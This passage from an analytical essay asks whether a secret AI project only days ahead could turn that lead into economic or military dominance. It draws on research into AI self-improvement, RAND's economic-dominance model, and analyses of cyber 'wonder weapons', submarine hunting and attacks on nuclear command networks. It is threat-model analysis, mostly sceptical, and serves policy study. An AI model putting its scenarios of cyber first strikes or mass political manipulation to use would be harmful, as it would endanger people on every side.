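But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one of the estimates they cite suggests, and everything else stays the same, the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, which would put the 9 per cent above it. The threshold goes back up if research inputs as a whole are growing faster than the calculation assumes, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

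An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. For example, if Claude had made engineers twice as productive five points ago and four times as productive now, the gain over those five points would be almost exactly 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Their note about the paper, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. The result is probably weak evidence that AI progress has not yet begun to sustain its own acceleration.

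Evidence from inside the laboratories shows that the use of AI has grown much faster than its proven effect. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the same account, report that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

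More code and spending don't necessarily mean more progress. In a METR survey, technical workers not drawn from a single laboratory reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far below the eightfold increase in code. A better sign of progress is that AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models chose better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

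METR has also tried a more direct test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make training another 1 per cent faster, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already excellent record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a speedup of about 4 per cent. AI agents had made only small contributions so far.

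The test may understate AI's ability, since the easy improvements were already gone, but a leading laboratory's best methods are highly refined too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that several prominent researchers think today's AI agents are making only the easy improvements. If they are right, a secret project that stole such an agent would improve quickly at first and then slow down, as its rival had.

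Forecasters disagree about how soon this might change. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that progress in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave it 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even then, each successor would not necessarily arrive sooner than the last.

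The start of self-sustaining AI improvement might be hard to see even after it had happened. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to more improvement in the next generation of AI, and below 1 its effects die away. The threshold does not correspond to any particular level of capability, and a project can cross it before anyone notices acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example because a company is buying more chips.

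The acceleration could start gradually. If Eth and Davidson's r were 1.1 and software had just taken 180 days to double, the next three doublings would take about 169, 159 and 149 days. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a run of good luck, and even the project's own staff might need a year or more to be sure. During that time, a three-day lead would still put the project's software little more than 1 per cent ahead.

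## Whether rivals catch up with an early leader

In most technologies, leaders lose ground because rivals copy them, buy from them or hire their staff. If the same happens in AI, rivals will soon catch up with a project that is 1 per cent ahead. But a lead could last, or even grow, without any sudden takeoff. The leader might keep its discoveries secret, or spend what it earns on more chips than anyone else can afford.

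### A short lead worth thirty years

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was slow. He accepted Christiano's view of the future, which he summed up as the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance of this happening at 30 per cent or more.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He applied the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine games in ten, to countries. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years might therefore be enough to dominate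 everyone else.

One reader replied that Germany's tanks would have run out of petrol, because the world of 1910 could not supply enough fuel and steel. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have captured enough industry first. Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from countries that were already large. A company that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. A state with a tenth of the world economy would need between three and four doublings, so the argument applies much better to a state project than to a start-up.

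Kokotajlo's comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't suit a lead of days. Even at 100 times the normal speed, a three-day lead is worth only 300 days of ordinary progress. For it to be worth 30 years, progress would have to be about 3,650 times faster than normal, or 365 times faster for a 30-day lead. In Kokotajlo's example the leader is six months ahead, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so even that lead would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times faster than normal.

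### Hoarding discoveries

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project might get far ahead. In the model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them. Everyone can use published discoveries, but only the project that made a secret discovery can use it. The project with the most secrets therefore knows more than any other project, even if the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

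For example, the world might publish 100 discoveries a month while the leader keeps six to itself and its closest rival keeps five. After a year the leader can use 1,272 discoveries and the rival 1,260. The gap grows every month but is still less than 1 per cent of either total. Hoarding therefore gives a large advantage only if the secret discoveries are unusually valuable, or if projects keep most of their discoveries secret. The second condition is more plausible now that the leading companies publish so little. Kokotajlo added that the gap would grow faster if each discovery also sped up research.

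He also considered whether the trailing projects could beat the leader by joining forces. He thought a coalition large enough to do so would have so many members that some would leak or sell its secrets to the leader. A single company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy much more easily than the rest of the economy can keep secrets from it. A secret state project would have the same advantage, since it could read everything its rivals published and steal some of their unpublished work.

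In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that one of the key arguments in his case was "importantly flawed". He still thought a slow takeoff could produce a decisive advantage, but he had come to believe that a takeoff spread across many projects makes such an advantage much less likely.

Whether a lead shrinks or grows depends partly on how AI tools spread between projects. If two projects are a year apart and both become ten times faster on the same day because they have bought the same AI tools, the follower needs only about five weeks to reach the leader's current position. If each project instead speeds up only when it builds its own AI researcher, the leader works at ten times the speed for a year before the follower speeds up, and by then is ten years of ordinary progress ahead.

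Theft makes the first case more likely. A state that steals an automated AI researcher soon after its rival builds one speeds up its own research at nearly the same time, though by less if it has fewer chips. A project that builds its own in secret and keeps out other countries' spies would be closer to the second case.

### Why a hoarder might run out of money

Christiano's main objection was that hoarding technology is expensive. Companies sell access to their inventions and use the money to fund more, so a project that sells nothing has less to spend than an ordinary competitor and gradually falls behind. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could grow faster by selling products. In his guest passage in Grace's notes, Christiano had also argued that a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so small groups usually sell or lease what they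 invent. Even in wartime, he expected allies to share technology until only a handful of factions remained.

Kokotajlo answered that this was true only in the long run. Investors and parent companies can support an unprofitable project for years, and he cited DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Another participant doubted that investors could keep this up in an economy that AI was transforming. If the economy doubled every year and the project's budget stayed the same, the project's share of the economy would fall to an eighth of its original size in three years. Kokotajlo conceded that a hoarding project might have more knowledge than anyone else and still lose some of its lead because it was becoming relatively poorer.

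A company can avoid part of this dilemma by selling the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked this suggestion. The leading AI companies now earn money from their models this way, keeping the weights and training methods secret, although customers can distil the models' outputs.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about states than about companies. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress sped up. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could tax an economy booming from publicly available AI and give the money to a project that kept all its discoveries secret. The project's budget would then grow with the economy, even though the project sold nothing.

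The secret project in the scenario could be funded by taxes, so Christiano's argument about money is much weaker against it than against a private company. But the size of a country's economy limits how much it can raise through taxes. If the country it is competing against has a larger economy and taxes it too, the secret project will still have less money, and export controls may prevent it from spending that money on the best chips.

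### RAND's model of economic dominance

The argument so far depends on historical examples and intuition. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses equations to work out when a leader pulls away and when rivals catch up. A decisive economic advantage is an early lead that economic feedback turns into lasting dominance, because no policy open to the follower can still close the gap. It does not imply that the leader can coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military or political dominance.

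The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three main gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in how much computing equipment they have. These gaps and ordinary capital determine the income gap. The gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means about a hundred times as much.

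During the head start, the leader gains ground for reasons outside the model. Once that extra push has faded, the gaps change as follows.

| Gap | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Technology (x) | λx·x + β·z |
| Deployment (z) | λz·z + ρ·x, minus τ·(z − h) if z is larger than h |
| Hardware (h) | λh·h + μ·y, where y is the income gap |

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. It is usually negative, because followers copy and catch up. With λx at −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years. A positive λx means that the gap widens because better AI speeds up AI research, as in a software intelligence explosion.

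The other symbols describe how the gaps affect each other. β measures how much an economy learns from using AI, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The term with τ slows deployment when the leader doesn't have enough hardware. In that case β multiplies the hardware gap instead of the deployment gap, since an economy learns only from the AI it can run.

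The gaps grow without limit if λx is positive, but they can also do so if it is negative. With plenty of hardware, this happens when β·ρ is greater than λx·λz. Using AI improves it and better AI gets used more, and the condition means that this loop is stronger than the follower's ability to catch up. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. The gaps then grow if β and ρ are both 0.3 (a product of 0.09) and close if both are 0.1 (a product of 0.01).

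When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition is β·μ > λx·(λh + μ). The leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more, and this raises its income again. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a rich leader.

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random, each value in a parameter's range being equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, investment responded either quickly or slowly, and each simulation covered 20 years. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which the gaps tended to close, and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

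| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

Rivals catch up in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start lasts three months or two years, because the parameters determine whether the gaps grow or close. A longer head start mainly makes the eventual gap larger.

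A growing gap can stay small. In more than a quarter of all runs, the gap tends to grow but the leader never reaches 100 times the follower's income, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30 per cent richer. Of the runs that do reach a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent have a positive λx, and these take about ten years on average to reach it. Nearly all the others depend on the hardware loop and tend to take longer.

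### What the simulations say about a short lead

The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so the simulations do not show that an early leader has an 80 per cent chance of pulling away. λx runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62 per cent of its range is positive, and every positive value makes the gaps grow, whatever the other parameters are. Most of the 80 per cent therefore follows from the range chosen for λx.

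The results depend heavily on whether λx is positive or negative. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative value, and the gap closed in 844 of those, or more than half. Only 82 of the negative-value runs, about 5 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap, compared with nearly 80 per cent of the positive-value runs. If the range had included only negative values, the main finding would have been that rivals usually catch up. The model's results therefore don't show whether early leads last, because that depends mostly on whether AI research speeds itself up, which is unresolved.

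The upper limit of 0.5 is also partly a guess. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that automation could make software progress three to six times faster, and chose a factor of four. He then assumed that only half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, because the rest leaks or rivals imitate it. A well-hidden project might keep much more than a quarter.

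Feedback within AI research alone, at a rate of 0.5 a year, doubles the logarithmic gap in about 1.4 years. A leader that was twice as good as its rival would be four times as good after 1.4 years, 16 times after 2.8 years and about 256 times after 4.2 years. That is extremely fast for an economy, but it is little help to a project that is only days ahead. Starting from a lead of 1 per cent, the technology gap would take about 12 years to reach 100-fold. Even with every feedback at its strongest and plenty of hardware, the income gap would still take about five years to reach 100-fold.

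If all software progress matters and none of the speed-up leaks, λx rises to about 4.2, and a 1 per cent lead would take roughly 18 months to become a 100-fold gap in technology. None of these calculations shows a victory within days, but they can't rule one out, because Sytsma holds λx constant, whereas in a true intelligence explosion it would rise as AI improved.

The simulated leaders' head start also never leaves them with less hardware than the follower, but a secret project probably would have less. It might have 1 per cent better technology and only a fifth of its rival's chips, which in the model is a technology gap of 0.01 and a hardware gap of −1.6. With λx at 0.5, feedback widens the technology gap at a rate of 0.005 a year. If β is only 0.1, a tenth of its maximum, the rival's greater experience narrows the gap at a rate of 0.16 a year, and the lead disappears in about three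 weeks. The secret project could avoid this only if its rival learned almost nothing from running AI on a large scale.

Sytsma also simulated whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader's income reached five times its own. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented the gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI research, but in only 12 per cent of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent.

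The defenders in the scenario would have to recognise the technological lead itself rather than wait for a large income gap, because a project that hides its best models and sells nothing might not raise its country's income at all until it uses them. The available measurements do not detect such a lead very well.

### How far behind are the followers now?

The best public evidence comes from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

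Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025. In Sytsma's model, growth from 7 to 8 points in about seven months is a rate of a little over 0.2 a year, which would mean that the leaders were pulling away. But the change is only one point, and one strong open model could reverse it. At most, these figures show that followers have stayed a few months behind.

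How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A state that relied on the general index could therefore underestimate its lead in hacking, which may matter more in a conflict.

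Estimates of the lag also depend on how the tests are designed. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the lag on Epoch AI's index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1. Interconnects argues that both this index and the US government's comparisons are incomplete, because they test programming with simple, standard tools instead of the more elaborate ones that developers train their models to use. In one online comparison of public and private tests, the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

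Even an accurate measure of a follower's lag may not show how long it will need to catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by taking a new open model and finding the date when a closed model first scored as well. In June, for example, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60. This method measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level. If a follower is four months behind by this measure and works at half the leader's speed, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current level.

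None of this measures a hidden state project, whose models outsiders can't test. Such a project might be ahead of its country's public models or, because secrecy can slow research, behind them. Released closed models also don't fully show how advanced the American side is, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

Tests would not reveal a lead of a few days even if both sides submitted their models, because at 8 points in four months, scores rise only about 0.2 points in three days. A company can also take more than three days to decide when to release a model. The public figures do suggest that a rival with good engineers could be a few months behind without stealing any weights. A state starting from that position would have to make up those months before it could take the lead.

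### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Policy could widen or narrow these gaps. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) described two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. The company thought American models were then at least several months ahead.

In the first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres and makes distillation harder. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing. China doesn't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States leaves these routes open or relaxes its export controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

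The argument behind the first scenario resembles the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

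Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the policies it recommends would also protect its models from distillation and help American companies sell AI abroad. Its description of the danger is also inconsistent. The introduction warns that Chinese firms could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the second scenario they are still slightly behind. The chip figures come from other analysts and may well be sound. The forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead is much less certain, because Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite years of export controls.

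Even the larger lead might not be decisive. By Kokotajlo's rough standard, a decisive lead is equivalent to 30 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. A 24-month lead would meet that standard if progress were 15 times faster than it was then, a 12-month lead if it were 30 times faster, and a four-month lead if it were 90 times faster. Anthropic expects the contest to continue and rejects the idea that one side can win for good.

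## Turning an AI lead into military superiority

A state with better AI than its rivals can't dominate them until it has turned that AI into weapons or some other kind of force. It has to conceive, design and test a weapon, produce it in useful numbers and give it to people who know how to use it. Then a leader has to decide to use it. AI could speed up the early steps enormously, but a project that starts three days ahead may finish no more than three days ahead.

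### From an idea to a weapon

AI would probably help most with ideas and designs. Thousands of copies of a capable model could compare possible weapons, do the engineering and write the software much faster than human teams. Simulations could replace some tests, but engineers would still have to try a new missile in the real world, because it might fail for reasons the simulation left out. Production needs machines, materials, and workers or robots. The invented figures below are for a weapon that would take eight years without AI.

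| Step | Months without AI | Months with very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idea and design | 36 | 1 |
| Tests | 12 | 4 |
| Building factories and producing the weapon | 36 | 18 |
| Deployment and training | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 96 | 29 |

Design is 36 times faster, but the whole process is only about three times faster. A rival three days behind, with equally good factories, would get the same weapon three days later. If the weapon were a drone and each side made 1,000 a day, the leader would stay 3,000 drones ahead. After a year, that would be less than 1 per cent of its total. A rival whose factories were 10 per cent more productive would overtake the leader in about a month.

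Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and add that robotics is advancing comparatively slowly. Numbers can also outweigh quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a force of better ones. The analysis uses a mathematical model that dates from the First World War. Under Lanchester's square law, the best-known model from that period, a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs weapons nine times as effective to fight to a draw.

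Mass-producing drones might suit a secret Chinese project, because China is short of advanced chips but not of factories. Aschenbrenner notes in *Situational Awareness* that China added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. But factories that make millions of drones are hard to hide, so the state would probably have to give up much of its secrecy before it had the weapons.

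Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold reduction would have to come from lower direct production costs.

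Pimpale argues that these also include a lot of engineering work, and that components are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about prices, but a cheaper weapon doesn't necessarily arrive sooner, and a state that is only days ahead can't wait until the mid-2030s.

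### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

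A century of progress in a decade is only ten times the normal speed. A three-day lead would be worth 20 years of military progress only at about 2,400 times the normal speed, so a lead of days falls far short of the 20-year standard, as it does of Kokotajlo's 30-year standard.

That progress would also have to reach the troops. Designs for guided bombs wouldn't have been enough for the coalition, which also needed the bombs themselves, aircraft to drop them and crews who had trained with both. It spent more than five months moving its forces into place and then over five weeks bombing Iraq before the 100-hour ground war began.

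Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even this victory fell far short of domination, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), points out that the United States later failed to impose the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, though not for lack of military capacity.

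Weisiger expects AGI to bring smaller gains against an advanced military than against an unprepared one. A competent army spreads out, hides and gives up ground to gain time, and no amount of intelligence would let an attacker break through without losses. It also adapts, as both sides in Ukraine have done by countering drones with jamming and simple netting. AI might even strengthen the defence, since defenders could use it to make a well-supplied position more dangerous to approach.

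Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that a lead of days would be enough. Part of his argument is that growth could reach tens of per cent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade at most. But at 30 per cent a year, an economy three days ahead of an equal rival is only 0.2 per cent larger. Even his case for a lead of months relies on the first superintelligences winning before anyone has deployed them widely. They might win by hacking, for example, or by threatening the other side's leaders with a limited number of drones. The case for a short lead therefore depends on weapons that don't need mass production.

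### Wonder weapons

RAND calls a sudden, decisive invention of this kind a "wonder weapon". Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, put it first among the dangers he described to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike". Mitre treats the slower effects of AGI as a separate problem, in which armed forces adopt it on a large scale and the balance between, for example, hiding and finding gradually shifts. A three-day lead could matter for a wonder weapon that was ready to use as soon as the model was, but it would hardly matter for these slower changes.

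A disarming cyberattack fits this description best, because software costs almost nothing to copy, which nearly eliminates the production step. Mitre asks what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent, at the touch of a button. They might find flaws in thousands of systems at once.

But attackers can only use a flaw in a system they can reach. Weisiger notes that even AGI would have no reliable way into an air-gapped computer, one physically disconnected from outside networks. An intelligence service that had spent years getting into its rival's networks might be able to put a new model to use within hours, while one without that access might spend its whole three-day lead looking for a way in.

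Cyberattacks have also done less damage in war than many people feared. Weisiger points to Russia, which had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine but never managed to disable Ukrainian society. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. It still sent bombers to hit the Iranian sites. A much better AI might achieve far more than human hackers have, so this record is only weak evidence. But victims can repair networks, so the attacker would have to do something permanent before the victims recovered.

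Mass political manipulation would cause no physical destruction. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, describes a scenario in which a state makes a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war, while its propaganda persuades the rival's elite that resistance would be futile. The essay predicts that AI would be very persuasive to people without AI help, but much less so to leaders with their own AI advisers, which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. In a close race, those advisers would be only a few days behind the AI doing the persuading.

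Weisiger doubts that any message could make soldiers, citizens or policymakers act against their core interests. He adds that people who suspected AI propaganda might become more nationalistic and harder to govern. A campaign to change a country's politics would also probably take months to succeed, and the rival would have the same model long before then.

The remaining possible routes to military superiority are finding all of a rival's nuclear weapons and disabling the networks that command them. Either could remove the threat of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence by sabotage, warns that such breakthroughs could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

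### Nuclear retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they argue that even a very powerful state can't fully impose its will on a rival with a secure second-strike capability. America's economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has little power to make either country give way on issues it cares about deeply. Between nuclear powers, willingness to take risks often matters more than relative strength.

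They describe three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroy all the weapons at once, block the launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are so hard to find. They can stay underwater for months, across tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, or by directing fleets of underwater drones. But the drones have limited endurance, and an attacker would need an enormous number of them. The defender could also sabotage drones that entered its waters, jam the attacker's sensors, or confuse them with recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines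 to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

AI seems better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles. America already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them for launchers. This might greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But defenders can respond cheaply, and without equally good AI, by covering roads with netting, building decoys, moving at night or under cloud, and driving faster.

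Command networks are perhaps the most plausible target for a new AI model, because the model could attack them through software. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and flying command posts, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might at least delay the order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt submarines and launchers. But hackers would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time beforehand, and if the targeted state found them, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

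A country might retaliate even if its leaders were no longer alive to order it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy says was meant to retaliate automatically if the leadership was dead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, however, that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it, and that in most accounts it passed launch authority to local commanders. An attacker would have to take seriously both automatic retaliation and retaliation by local commanders.

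The last option is to intercept the missiles, which travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach their targets in under half an hour. Attackers can surround real warheads with decoys that cost much less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, a system that the United States is discussing might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. The *Second Strike* essay notes that even by the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build. A state could also deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle it in.

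Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. He expects better sensors to find the quietest submarines, tiny drones to sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent. But if those missiles had been nuclear, the 1 per cent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions. Most of his methods also need factories and years of production, so they would help a state with a long lead rather than a short one.

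### What a nearly perfect first strike leaves

Even a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a nuclear arsenal could be a catastrophe for the attacker. According to the summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could do vast harm to the United States.

The *Second Strike* essay puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. The table assumes that China could launch all of them, and that the attacker also has a missile defence with a 90% chance of stopping each surviving warhead. No country has a defence that good against a large attack.

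| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Average number that get past the defence | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 3 | 96% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6 | 47% |

Even if an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of its opponent's warheads and had an excellent defence, it would have a nearly even chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory.

These averages understate how much the outcome could vary, because warheads on the same submarine survive or are destroyed together. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If a rival had ten submarines at sea, an attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 per cent each, the chance would be about 90 per cent.

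Experts disagree about the value of a strike that destroys most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy says most academics think that destroying 90 per cent would achieve little, since the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. But American policy has long followed the idea of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. In a desperate crisis, a government that thought this way might be tempted by a strike that would destroy 99 per cent of the arsenal. In the discussion under *Second Strike*, the essay's author argues that a state willing to absorb more damage needs a smaller lead before it will attack, and that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms than a democratic one. A secret project seeking dominance might well belong to an authoritarian government.

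If that government were China's, it would face a harder target than America would. American submarines sail directly into the Atlantic and Pacific, whereas Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow channels where the US Navy could listen for them. An attacker that knew only roughly where a submarine was would have to bombard a large area of sea, and China has few warheads to spare. The United States has no mobile launchers, so its land-based missiles would be easier to find, but its submarines could retaliate on their own.

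### A period of vulnerability

The main reply to Winter-Levy and Lalwani is that AI might advance faster than states can adapt. Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived because a disarming strike, though physically possible, would be far too expensive. A state with much better AI could build dense networks of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles and submarines, but might have to spend more on each one than the leader spent on countering it.

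Pimpale illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The attacker could still add cheap decoys.

Pimpale's projects would also take years and would be visible from abroad. America doesn't plan to launch the first satellite in its own radar network until 2028. His argument is a serious warning about a long lead, but a rival days behind could start building the same things almost immediately.

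A breakthrough in software would leave much less time to react. Winter-Levy concedes that dangerous "windows of vulnerability" can open if AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. He also points out that other countries might not notice if an AI system suddenly got much better at analysing intelligence a state already collects. There would be no new satellites or sensors to see. Such a breakthrough is probably the best route for a secret project with a short lead, provided that its state already has the data and enough accurate weapons within range.

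The window for using a military advantage could also close quickly. Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect armed forces to take far longer to test a new capability and rewrite their plans than AI takes to produce it, especially when a mistake could mean nuclear war. The US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, but never good enough to carry out a disarming strike. If the window lasted only three days, the state would have no time to move forces into position and would have to attack with those already deployed.

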